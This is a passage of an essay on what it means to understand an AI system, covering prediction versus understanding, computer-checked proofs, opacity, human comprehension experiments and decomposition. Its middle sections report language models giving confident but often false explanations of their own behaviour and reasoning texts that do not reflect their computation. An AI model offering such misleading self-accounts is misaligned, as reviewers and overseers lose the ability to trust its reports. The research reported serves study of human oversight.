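Accurate prediction seems to be a better sign of understanding than recitation, but a system can also predict accurately without understanding. Chen and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations, and the other calculates it from a formula based on Newton's laws. The formula ignores air resistance, so on one test it gets 76% of the answers right while the table gets 83%. Many people would still say that the formula captures more about falling objects, because it states how distance depends on time. Someone who measured understanding by test scores would have to rank the table higher.

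The two systems in that example both make mistakes, but an analyst with an exact copy of a trained network can predict its behavior perfectly. Whenever someone asks what the network will do with an input, she runs the copy and reads off the answer. She may still know no more about how the network works than the person who asked.

The analyst does not understand the network by De Regt's criterion for intelligible theories, because she can do nothing without an exact calculation. The compression formula does not rule her out. If the copy takes 1.6 million bits, it is far longer than a record of the network's output for 1,000 lists, but shorter than a record for any number above about 14,300. A record for the 250 million lists used in training would take 28 billion bits, so the copy compresses the network's behaviour enormously. Queloz and Beckmann can exclude the analyst only by another part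 of their definition, which requires the understander to possess the mental model, because she keeps hers in a computer.

In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) cites a Jorge Luis Borges story in which an empire's cartographers make a map as large as the empire, and later generations find it useless. Demichelis concludes that a model meant to explain an AI system has to contain less information than the system, as a map has to contain less than the territory.

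The comparison is a little unfair to the analyst, because her copy is still useful. According to the philosopher James Woodward, whom Chen and colleagues cite, people who understand how something works can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The analyst can answer many of these questions by changing one number in the input and running the copy again, or by switching off part of the network and seeing what it does. Researchers who study networks routinely do this, and it is one way to come to understand them.

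But each run shows the analyst what the network does with only one list, and she has to choose the list. If someone asks her about the numbers from 40 to 55, she will correctly predict that a single-stage network fails. To find out whether there is any kind of list on which it fails, she can only keep trying lists, and she may never try consecutive integers. An engineer who knows that the network has trouble with closely spaced numbers can immediately name a list on which it will fail. The analyst can correctly predict every case she is given and still be surprised by a failure when the network goes into use.

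This may be why *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* holds that scientists would not be satisfied with a hypothetical system whose predictions were always correct, however much it did for science. (Whether a reviewer should be satisfied with such a system is a separate matter, because she may want something other than what a scientist wants.)

### Verifying: proofs nobody can follow

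A proof is supposed to settle every case at once, which no number of test runs can do. A proof can do this even if nobody understands why the result is true.

The classic example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Their strategy is quite easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one. They then showed that every arrangement is reducible, which means that if a map contains it, one can shrink the map and turn a four-colouring of the smaller map into a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map needs only four colours, because the original was the smallest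 that needed five. The original therefore needs only four as well, which is a contradiction.

The computer took more than a thousand hours to check that the arrangements were reducible. No human could work through the same steps in a lifetime.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had accepted a new kind of proof, one that relies on a computer. They can survey a traditional proof, going through it until they see that the conclusion follows. For the new kind, they depend on evidence that the computer and its program worked properly, which Tymoczko compared to evidence from an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better reasons to trust computers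 than the Martians have to trust Simon.

Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof lets people recognize it as a proof but doesn't affect whether it is one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that mathematicians had always relied on evidence of this kind, since anyone who uses a long calculation has to trust whoever carried it out.

That dispute is about whether mathematicians know the theorem, and later work largely settled its practical side. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof-checking program could verify in full, including the computer's part. This left very little room for mistakes, but it didn't help anyone better understand why four colours are enough. The mathematician William Thurston had already suggested, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), that the controversy came from mathematicians' desire to understand the theorem as well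 as know that it was true, rather than from doubts about the proof.

The same issue has returned on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

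Zhu and colleagues report that the Association for Human Mathematics responded to the release by calling for a "return to a vision of science that centers human understanding". They also report that winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, have warned more generally that using mathematical problems as a benchmark for AI can put producing solutions ahead of human understanding. Both concerns would apply even if all 722 results were correct, because people would still have to work out what many of them mean for the rest of mathematics and which ideas in them are worth using again.

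Scientific understanding, as described in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), includes the ability to explain the claims, assumptions, methods and limitations of a piece of work, and to challenge it and reject it if necessary. A mathematician who has a Lean proof she can't follow may be able to explain what the theorem claims and assumes, but not the method. She can still make an important challenge by asking whether the formal statement means the same as the one in the manuscript. Lean can't check this, because it only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement as written.

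Verification is sometimes what a person needs. If somebody proved that a network correctly sorts every list of 16 different numbers between 1 and 128, anyone who only needed to sort such lists could use it with confidence, and the proof would be more useful to them than an engineer's rough explanation. But the proof wouldn't show whether it can sort lists of 17 numbers, or help them repair the network. Someone also has to decide what to prove, and a person who doesn't understand the system may leave out a property that matters.

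### Opacity and transparency

These accounts describe people, but much of the literature instead describes systems as opaque or transparent. The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), he calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time, meaning those that bear on what she can learn or justify by using it. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if she could not possibly know them all, given the kind of being she is.

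A secret model is opaque to an outside reviewer, but not essentially so if the company could fix that by sharing some files. The computer's part of the four-colour proof is a better candidate for essential opacity, because it has more steps than any human could go through. Whether a trained network is essentially opaque depends on what counts as relevant. If every multiplication does, no human can know all the relevant elements of a large model's answer. If a short account of the mechanism would be enough, the network may be opaque only until someone finds that account. Humphreys's definition leaves both readings open. It also covers only what a person knows, and the driver with her manual shows that people can know a great deal about a thing without understanding it.

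Kathleen Creel divides transparency into three kinds in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the overall procedure the system follows. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved.

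In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton describes three ways people can understand a model. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take in the whole of it and work through its calculation in a reasonable time. Researchers have since tested this with volunteers. A model has *decomposability* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* requires that people understand how the training procedure behaves, for instance that they can prove it will settle on a single solution.

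A system can have some of these kinds of transparency and lack others. Suppose a lender uses a model that takes 10,000 facts about each applicant, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. An analyst at the lender knows this procedure and has read the short program that carries it out, so the model is functionally and structurally transparent to her. One night a fault in another system causes incomes to arrive in pence instead of pounds, and everyone's scores jump. She still understands the algorithm and the code, but she lacks run transparency because she can't explain that night's scores until she looks at the input data.

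In Lipton's terms, the same model is decomposable, since each input has a name and each weight shows how much that input counts. It is also algorithmically transparent if the lender fitted it by a standard method that provably finds a single best set of weights. But it is not simulatable, because at ten seconds per multiplication the analyst would need about 28 hours to calculate one applicant's score by hand. Lipton notes that very large linear models and unwieldy lists of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also warns against reading too much into single weights. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age or immune problems, because the people most at risk are often the ones who get vaccinated.

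Developers of a trained network can achieve run transparency by recording every number the network computes for a given input. But they usually don't know what algorithm the network has learned, so they can't say how its weights carry that algorithm out. For the small network that sorts ten numbers, Urdshals and Urdshals supplied much of the missing functional transparency by describing its mechanism in words.

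## Measuring comprehensibility by what people can do

If understanding shows in how a person handles new cases, researchers can measure it by counting how many new cases people get right. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed a standard of this kind in 1988, with three criteria for systems that learn from data. A system meets the *weak* criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the *strong* criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. It meets the *ultra-strong* criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better at the task than people who studied only the data.

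Most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion. The strong criterion concerns form, so a system could meet it with thousands of rules that nobody can follow. Only the ultra-strong criterion requires anyone to learn something. According to *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), nobody had tried to show that a system met this criterion, mainly because researchers had no practical way to measure whether people comprehend a set of rules.

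### A comprehension test for programs

Muggleton and colleagues based their measure on school tests in which children read a passage and answer questions about it. People from a population S briefly study a program P. Then, when they can no longer see P, they use it to classify new cases drawn at random from those it covers. Their average accuracy is C(S, P), the comprehensibility of P to S.

On this definition, a program's comprehensibility is always measured for a particular group of readers. Flint left open who the reader of a story is, but here the experimenter has to specify the readers. Sixteen computer science students at Imperial College London, all with a strong background in logic, tried the questions in advance, and 13 got everything right. The main experiment used 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, who had less programming experience and made more mistakes.

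The students read four short programs about a family tree. Each program defined a relation called only "p", and the students answered seven questions about which people it related. One program used four rules to define p as "grandparent". One of these rules says that X is p of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is the mother of Y. The other programs defined grandfather, great-grandparent and ancestor.

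Each student saw two of the programs with an extra relation, p1, which meant "father or mother". This shortens the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three. It is a small case of what Flint calls factorization, except that the label "p1" doesn't explain what the new part means. The extra relation did not help in general. It gave a marginally significant advantage only for great-grandparent, among students who saw meaningless labels instead of "father" and "mother" and had not yet been asked what p meant.

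Students who worked out what a program meant did much better on questions about it than those who got it wrong. On the grandparent program, those who gave p a correct name averaged 6.56 right answers out of 7, against 5.04 for those who named it incorrectly. On the ancestor program, the averages were 5.75 and 3.08. Students who can follow a program may simply be better at naming it, so these differences don't show that a good name makes a program easier to use. Asking students to name the relation before answering the questions did not improve their answers.

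The ancestor program was also the hardest, and only 32 students named it correctly. It has half as many rules as the long version of great-grandparent, but two of them refer to the relation they define. Flint's warning that a simple description is not necessarily a short one seems to hold here.

The experiment departed slightly from the definition because the students saw the program again alongside the questions, so it measured how well they could use a program in front of them rather than how much they had taken in.

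### Teaching people what a machine has learned

Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion in their second experiment. They disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about invented chemicals and gave examples to Metagol, a system that learns by *inductive logic programming*. This method searches for a short set of logical rules that fits all the examples, and Metagol found the right ones.

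Twenty-two students tried to find the rules from the same examples, and only one succeeded. The others averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new chemicals, and 5.24 after reading Metagol's rules. Another 21 students, who read the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

The improvement is large, but part of it may have come from students being more willing to answer after they saw the rules. Five of the seven questions in the original test asked whether a statement was true. If the chemistry version had the same form, a student who guessed on those five would get 2.5 right on average, which is more than the students got before they saw the rules. So many of them presumably gave no answer or said they didn't know.

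Later experiments express the benefit of an explanation as a difference between two groups:

E = C_explained − C_unaided

C_explained is the average score of people who study the machine's explanation, and C_unaided is the average score of people who study the examples on their own. Suppose 60 loan officers learn to predict a lending model's decisions. Thirty of them study past decisions and then predict an average of 12 out of 20 new ones correctly, or 60%. The other thirty also read an explanation of the model and average 15 out of 20, or 75%. The effect is C_explained − C_unaided = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, so the explanation raised the average score by 15 percentage points. If the second group had averaged 11 out of 20, the effect would have been −0.05, meaning the officers would have predicted better without the explanation.

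### When a correct explanation does harm

Negative effects do occur. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, studied them with a game in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different enough that few people would notice. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, probably in part because the adults already knew how to play, so the game had to be disguised.

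A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned the rules into explanations made of text and pictures. They recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose initial play was neither very good nor very bad. Half of these people practised on their own, and the other half also saw the explanations.

The explanations helped people play positions winnable in two moves. The rule for these positions is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, where a pair is two of the three territories you need, with the third still free. Your opponent can block only one pair, so you win with the other. The explanations made no difference for positions winnable in one move. For positions winnable in three, people played worse after reading the explanations than before, although the rules were correct.

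Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with a *cognitive window*, a pair of limits that an explanation has to stay within if it is to help. One limit concerns learning. The researchers assume that people learn rules by searching among possible ones, and they estimate the number of possibilities as

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n),

where n is the number of rules, m is the number of patterns a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in one rule. In the island game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each additional rule multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities and four give about a million. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which give about 34 billion. The researchers estimated that their online participants could cope with two rules and a group of university students with four.

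The other limit is that applying the explanation must take less mental work than solving the problem with only the most basic knowledge of the game. The researchers estimate this work by adding up the symbols a person has to handle at each step, so a board of nine squares counts as ten, one for the board and one for each square. Counting pairs saves a player from thinking through every reply her opponent could make. When she can win at once, she has no replies to think through, so an explanation can't make the task easier.

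The idea is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers estimated how many rules people could cope with from participants' written descriptions of their strategies, then used that estimate to explain the same participants' results. The student comparison had only seven people in one group and two in the other. A proper test would set the limits in advance and predict which explanations will do harm in a different game.

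The descriptions also show that people can play well without being able to explain how. Nobody gave a good account of how to win in three moves. Yet the students who had seen the explanations had chosen the right move in 14 of the 19 such positions they were asked about, even though the researchers had deliberately favoured positions where a student had hesitated or gone wrong. These students had something of the grandmaster's feel for a position. Queloz and Beckmann count that as understanding, but Hills would not.

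One way to keep an explanation within the window may be to teach it in stages. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people who had never programmed about merge sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly merging shorter lists that are already in order. Learning to merge before learning to sort improved people's comprehension, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones. Flint's definition similarly assumes that a reader can take the parts of an artifact one at a time.

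### Explanations that impress AI judges

The chemistry students read Metagol's rules directly, but for the game and merge-sort trials, experts wrote templates by hand to turn the learned rules into readable explanations. Each new subject needs new templates. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step with language models. An inductive logic programming system learned a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Two language models described the resulting programs in plain English, and two others each combined these descriptions into explanations. The two models that wrote the explanations then scored them alongside a fifth model, so two of the three judges were also rating their own work. The researchers checked the best-scoring texts for errors and chose one for each of three tasks.

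The strategy is to choose the test that gives the most information about where the fault is. If eight components are equally suspect, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives one bit, the most a yes-or-no test can give. A test that separates one component from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits. The researchers scored people by how much information their chosen tests would give, relative to the best test available.

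The analysis covered 144 people. Forty learned from examples alone, 62 also read the AI-written explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related problems, finding a blockage in a network of pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

The AI judges' ratings had not predicted this result. They had rated the AI-written explanations above the handmade ones from earlier experiments, including those about the island game, some of which had helped people. The judges used expert-written answers as a reference, so they did not rank the two kinds of text that people read in the trial. Ai and colleagues think the AI-written texts were too long and detailed for the task, which the judges were not instructed to penalise.

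When the researchers looked only at people who had done well on their first question, the expert explanations did produce a clear benefit in circuits and the AI-written ones did not. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and one question is a rough way to sort people by ability. The AI-written explanations came from models released around the beginning of 2025. Newer models might write better ones, but showing this would require testing the explanations on people, because a high score from another model doesn't establish it.

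### Feeling that one understands

An easier method is to ask people whether they understand. Its main weakness is the *illusion of explanatory depth*, a term the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced in 2002. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that people in their studies felt they knew how things such as bicycles and zips work, but their confidence collapsed when they had to explain them in detail. The same paper reports a similar finding about AI from Chromik and colleagues. People who had read explanations of a model felt they understood it, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

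*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) more directly separates the feeling of understanding a system from the ability to predict it. Participants tried to predict whether a system would judge the sentiment of sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers added noise to the system's ratings of individual words, participants predicted its judgements less accurately but rated it no less predictable. The researchers suspect that participants mistook their own opinions of the sentences for insight into the system. If so, the illusion may be particularly strong for language models, because people feel competent to judge language.

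*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that AI-written explanations of charts about a model's behaviour increased perceived understanding and perceived trust among 128 people. Given the results above, it is hard to tell whether the explanations helped people understand the charts or only made them feel that they did.

People's impressions are sometimes right. Muggleton and colleagues describe an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues (2011) that compared formats for presenting the same kind of decision rules. People worked faster and more accurately with tables than with the other formats, and they also said that tables were the easiest to use. The researchers could confirm this impression only because they had also measured performance.

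A person could do well on a test of predicting a model's output and still be badly prepared to catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants saw a model's estimates of apartment prices and then made their own. The models used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see the calculation. Those who saw the calculation with two facts were best at predicting the model's estimates, an ability Lipton calls simulatability. But participants who could see the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

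### Predicting language models from their explanations

A rule learned by Metagol is its own explanation, so someone who learns the rule knows what the system does. A language model's account of its own behaviour is separate text that can be false, so researchers need to know whether reading it helps anyone predict what the model will do.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test. Suppose a model reads a description of a flat and answers that it would not suit someone in a wheelchair. A predictor sees the description and the answer, then guesses how the model will answer a different question about the same flat, such as whether a parent with a pushchair could get in easily. The predictor guesses again after reading the model's explanation, which might mention steps at the entrance. If the guesses improve over many such questions, the explanations contain useful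 information about the model. This is the same subtraction as in the island game, applied to one predictor before and after it reads the explanation.

Changing the question matters because an explanation can reveal the original answer. Someone who reads "No, because there are steps" can repeat "No" without learning anything about how the model reaches its answers.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a test of this kind with both people and AI judges. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces people altogether. It trains a second model to predict the first, with and without explanations, and uses the difference in accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. In support, it cites earlier work in which such scores correlated with people's own evaluations of explanations. This is a reason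 to use the method for a first selection, but the circuit trial suggests that the selected explanations should still be tested with people. The comparison is imperfect because the trial's AI judges rated explanations instead of using them to make predictions.

Results with AI predictors are discouraging so far. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked two language models to explain their unusual behaviour and mistakes, and gave the explanations to five other models of very different ability. The explanations did not help any of the five predict how the first two would respond if the prompt changed. The researchers then trained the two models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A reader who already has a fair idea of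 how a model behaves has more accuracy to lose when an explanation is false.

People also do badly with the chain of reasoning that many models write before they answer, which seems to reveal how the model works. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read such texts and tried to identify which earlier steps a given step had actually depended on. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Answers that a large majority agreed on were right only 40% of the time. The texts read like a coherent argument, and people seem to have assumed that the model's computation followed the same steps.

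This is a problem for a reviewer who hopes to check her reading of a model's reasoning by asking colleagues. They may well agree with her because they find the same story natural, even if it doesn't describe the model.

### What the scores leave out

The chemistry students could apply Metagol's rules without knowing why chemicals should behave that way. There was no reason, since the researchers had invented the chemistry. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) makes the same point about experts. A doctor may understand what a diagnostic rule means and use it correctly on new patients without knowing why it works. The paper calls such a model explainable but not yet explained.

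The gap between predicting a system's output and being able to repair it is wider for a trained network. Someone could score well at predicting a single-stage network's output without knowing that it has an attention layer, so a high score wouldn't be evidence that they could repair it.

The programs in these experiments are also tiny. The longest in the family-tree experiment had eight rules, and the Imperial students needed about 20 minutes for all four programs, or five minutes each. At that rate, one person would need over 230 hours to be tested on all 2,801 parts in the earlier worked example. Even a perfect score would show only that she understood each part separately. Kovalerchuk and colleagues imagine a decision tree with hundreds of branching points, where a person can understand any small piece but not the whole.

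The limit to "brief study" is a further restriction. A mechanic learns about engines over several years, and an explanation that doesn't help a beginner after ten minutes may still help someone who works with the system every day. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) adds that Michie's criteria cover only communication from the machine to the person. Reviewers usually learn about a system by asking questions and running their own tests, which a fixed explanation doesn't let them do.

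For safety, the most serious limitation is that the definition draws new cases at random. Suppose a test asks people whether a single-stage network will sort each of 20 random lists correctly. Someone who wrongly believes that the network sorts everything will say yes each time and almost certainly score 100%. Someone who knows about its weakness will score the same, so explaining the weakness has no measured effect. If the tester replaces ten of the random lists with runs of consecutive integers, on which the network fails, the uninformed person scores 50% and the informed one 100%, so the same explanation has a measured effect of 50 percentage points.

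The score depends on the choice of questions as much as on the explanation. A tester can correct for this by including rare cases, but only if she already knows which rare cases matter.

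## When understanding the parts gives understanding of the whole

Suppose a reviewer can answer any question about any one of the 2,801 parts of the program in the earlier worked example, and knows which parts pass results to which. It seems to follow that she understands the program. Flint's definition depends on this inference at every level, because it lets a reader understand an artifact through its parts and the glue that joins them.

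She could know all of this and still not understand the program. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, describes a complex system roughly as one with many parts that interact so that "it is not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole". He meant that the inference is difficult in practice. The parts and their interactions determine what the whole does, but someone who knows all of them may be unable to work it out.

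### Rooms and cubicles

Simon uses a building to explain when people can understand a whole from its parts. The outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, temperatures within each room even out in a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

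Simon calls a system like this *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. In the short run, each part behaves almost as if the others weren't there. In the long run, the others affect it only through their total or average behavior.

A building with two rooms, A and B, of two cubicles each is small enough to calculate. Let the coupling between two cubicles be the number of degrees per hour that one warms for each degree by which the other is hotter. Suppose it is 1 between the cubicles of a room and 0.01 between matching cubicles of different rooms. Cubicle A1 then warms at the rate

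(A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1),

and the other three follow the same pattern. Differences inside a room fade at a rate of about 2 per hour, since the warmer cubicle cools while the cooler one warms. The difference between the average temperatures of the rooms fades at 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 per hour. A difference that fades at rate r shrinks to e^(−rt) of its original size after t hours, so two hours leave about 2% of the differences inside a room and 96% of the difference between rooms.

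| Temperatures in degrees | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| After 2 hours, coupling of 0.01 between rooms | 24.8 | 24.6 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| After 100 hours, coupling of 0.01 between rooms | 18.5 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| After 2 hours, coupling of 1 between rooms | 17.7 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 17.3 |

Someone who studied room A alone would predict about 25 degrees after two hours and be off by only 0.3 degrees. To follow the slow drift after that, she needs only one thermometer per room, because room B affects room A's average in the same way whether B's cubicles start at 12 and 8 degrees or both at 10.

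Now suppose a builder replaces the wall between the rooms with a thin partition, so that the coupling across it is also 1. Differences between the rooms then fade at a rate of 2, as fast as differences inside them, and the prediction for room A on its own is wrong by more than 7 degrees. The observer still knows every cubicle and connection exactly. But the four cubicles now form a ring with equal coupling, so she has as much reason to group A1 with B1 as with A2.

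Weak connections can also add up. If a cubicle has a hundred neighbours in other rooms, each with a coupling of 0.01, then for each degree of temperature difference it exchanges as much heat with all of them together as with the other cubicle in its own room.

Simon says that very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, but that many natural and social ones are. He admits that this impression may be biased, because people may largely fail to notice or understand complex systems that lack this structure. A commentary with the same title as his paper points out that real systems have cross-cutting connections, and that Simon hopes these matter less than the others. Simon found an exception in economics. Most industries deal mainly with a few others, but consumers have strong links to nearly all of them, so he had to modify his account to allow for consumption.

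### Sums and simulations

A whole is easiest to understand when it is just the sum of its parts. The philosopher William Wimsatt's *Aggregativity* (1997) lists four conditions that a property of the whole must meet to be such a sum. Rearranging the parts or swapping in equivalent ones must leave the property unchanged. Adding or removing a part must change only its amount. The property must stay the same however the system is divided and reassembled. The parts must not strengthen or weaken one another's contributions to it.

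An aircraft's weight meets these conditions, but its handling does not. If engineers move the engines forward, the aircraft weighs the same but flies differently. A sorting program's correctness also fails the conditions, because swapping two lines of the program can break it. A reviewer who averages the test scores of a program's parts and reports the result as the program's score is wrongly assuming that correctness, like weight, doesn't depend on how the parts are arranged.

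In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006), Wimsatt warns that people can easily make this sort of mistake by relying on an approximation that hides the interactions, or by assuming that what is true under one division of a system is true under others. He adds that evolved systems in particular may need several complementary divisions. The commenter on Flint's essay had the same difficulty with a designed system, the program that can be divided by role or by type of data.

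At the other extreme, the only way to find out what some wholes do is to run them. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls this an innocent form of emergence. A property of a system is *weakly emergent* if simulation is the only way to derive it from the complete facts about the parts.

Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* illustrates the idea with cellular automata, in which every cell of a grid follows the same simple rule. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, each cell is on or off. At every step, an on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off cell turns on if exactly three are. Anyone can learn this rule in a minute, but one starting pattern of five on cells, the R-pentomino, changes unpredictably for 1,103 steps before it settles into still, blinking and travelling shapes. People learned this by running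 it, just as the analyst with an exact copy of a network has to run it to learn what it does with a list.

It is hard to be sure that a property is weakly emergent, because somebody may yet find a shortcut. In the Game of Life, a different group of five squares, the glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. A person who knows this can tell, without simulating them, that four million steps will move an unobstructed glider a million squares diagonally. It therefore seems better to ask how much of the simulation someone can skip than whether they can skip it.

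### A microprocessor with no secrets

The glider helps because it is a larger part whose behavior can be described on its own. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines a case in which researchers know the smallest parts and all the connections but have to find the larger parts themselves.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I computer. A nearly identical version ran an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its roughly 3,500 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate every transistor while the chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then studied the chip with methods that neuroscientists commonly use on brains.

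"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment in which each transistor in a chip was forced permanently on, to check whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. The chip failed on all three games for 1,560 transistors, on two games for 200, and on just one game for 186. The transistors carry out basic operations such as addition, and none is specialised for any game, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that some are specialised for Donkey Kong.

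Other methods also produced results that looked meaningful. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though they weren't directly involved in setting it. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs showed little correlation, but Jonas and Kording badly mispredicted the group's activity when they treated the transistors as independent. A method for detecting influence between regions correctly showed that the registers, where the chip stores the numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. For Pitfall, though, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

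Jonas and Kording could tell how far these results fell short because computer science students learn how a processor works. It repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, and changes a stored number or communicates with the outside. The unit that does the arithmetic contains adders, which consist of logic gates, each made from a few transistors. The processor is close to a comprehensible artifact in Flint's sense, but none of the methods recovered this explanation of it.

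An engineer with the same wiring diagram might well do better. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) discusses an essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik on whether a biologist could fix a radio, and says that an engineer who has drawn the circuit diagram has understood how the radio works. That may be true of a radio, since the engineer probably recognises the usual groups of components, but Jonas and Kording had a complete diagram of the chip and it wasn't enough. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

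They also acknowledge that the games were a poor way to probe the chip, because each game uses many of the chip's functions at once. They would have learned more by switching off transistors while the chip repeated a single calculation. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes how researchers might work through the chip module by module until they had a description that would satisfy an engineer, but notes that nobody knows whether a brain has modules that fit together this way. Researchers who try to take neural networks apart have the same doubt about those networks.

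The study shows that the parts must be at the right level, but I don't think it refutes the inference from understanding the parts to understanding the whole. If a reader treats the transistors as the direct parts of the chip, she needs the whole wiring diagram to see how they fit together. Once she understands the adders and registers, she has much less to connect.

### Contracts between parts

Engineers can design a system to divide conveniently by deciding in advance what each part may expect from the others. An *interface contract* states what a part guarantees if its surroundings meet certain assumptions.

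For example, a program might look up numbers by binary search. This method checks the middle of a list, discards the half that can't contain the number, and repeats. It is guaranteed to find any number in the list if the list is sorted. If another part of the program runs first and is guaranteed to sort any list, then the program can find any number in any list. A reader can check this from the two guarantees without reading the code for either part.

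In general, the inference from parts to whole is valid if someone can show that every assumption a part makes follows from the guarantees of the other parts or from what users promise. (She also has to show that the guarantees together add up to what the whole should do.)

Now suppose a developer replaces the sorting part with a single-stage sorting network. An accurate contract for the network would include the assumption that the numbers are not too close together. When a user enters the numbers 40 to 55 in scrambled order, the network returns them in the wrong order, and the search may discard the half that contains the number she wants. Both parts meet their contracts, but the program fails because nothing guarantees that the numbers entered are far enough apart.

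Contracts can save a reviewer a lot of work. The 2,801 parts in the worked example form 2,801 × 2,800 / 2 = 3,921,400 pairs. Without contracts, if she needed a quarter of an hour to rule out unwanted interactions in each pair, the review would take more than 450 years of full-time work. With contracts, she can check each part once against the contracts of the parts it uses.

A reviewer has to be careful when contracts depend on each other in a circle. If two drivers meet at a narrow bridge and each promises to cross as soon as the other has crossed, both can keep their promises without either ever crossing. Some circular arguments do work. If every part starts correctly, and each behaves correctly at one step as long as the others did at the step before, then all of them behave correctly at every step.

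### Small errors in many stories

Contracts help only if they are true, and a large system has many of them. At the earlier error rate of one in a thousand, the chance that every story holds is about 6% for the smaller program, which has 2,801 stories, and about three in a billion for the six-level program, which has 19,608. To be 95% sure that every story about the smaller program holds, a reviewer would need an error rate of no more than about one in 55,000.

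An engineer tracing a single fault is much better off because she relies on only 28 stories, and there is a 97% chance that all of them are true.

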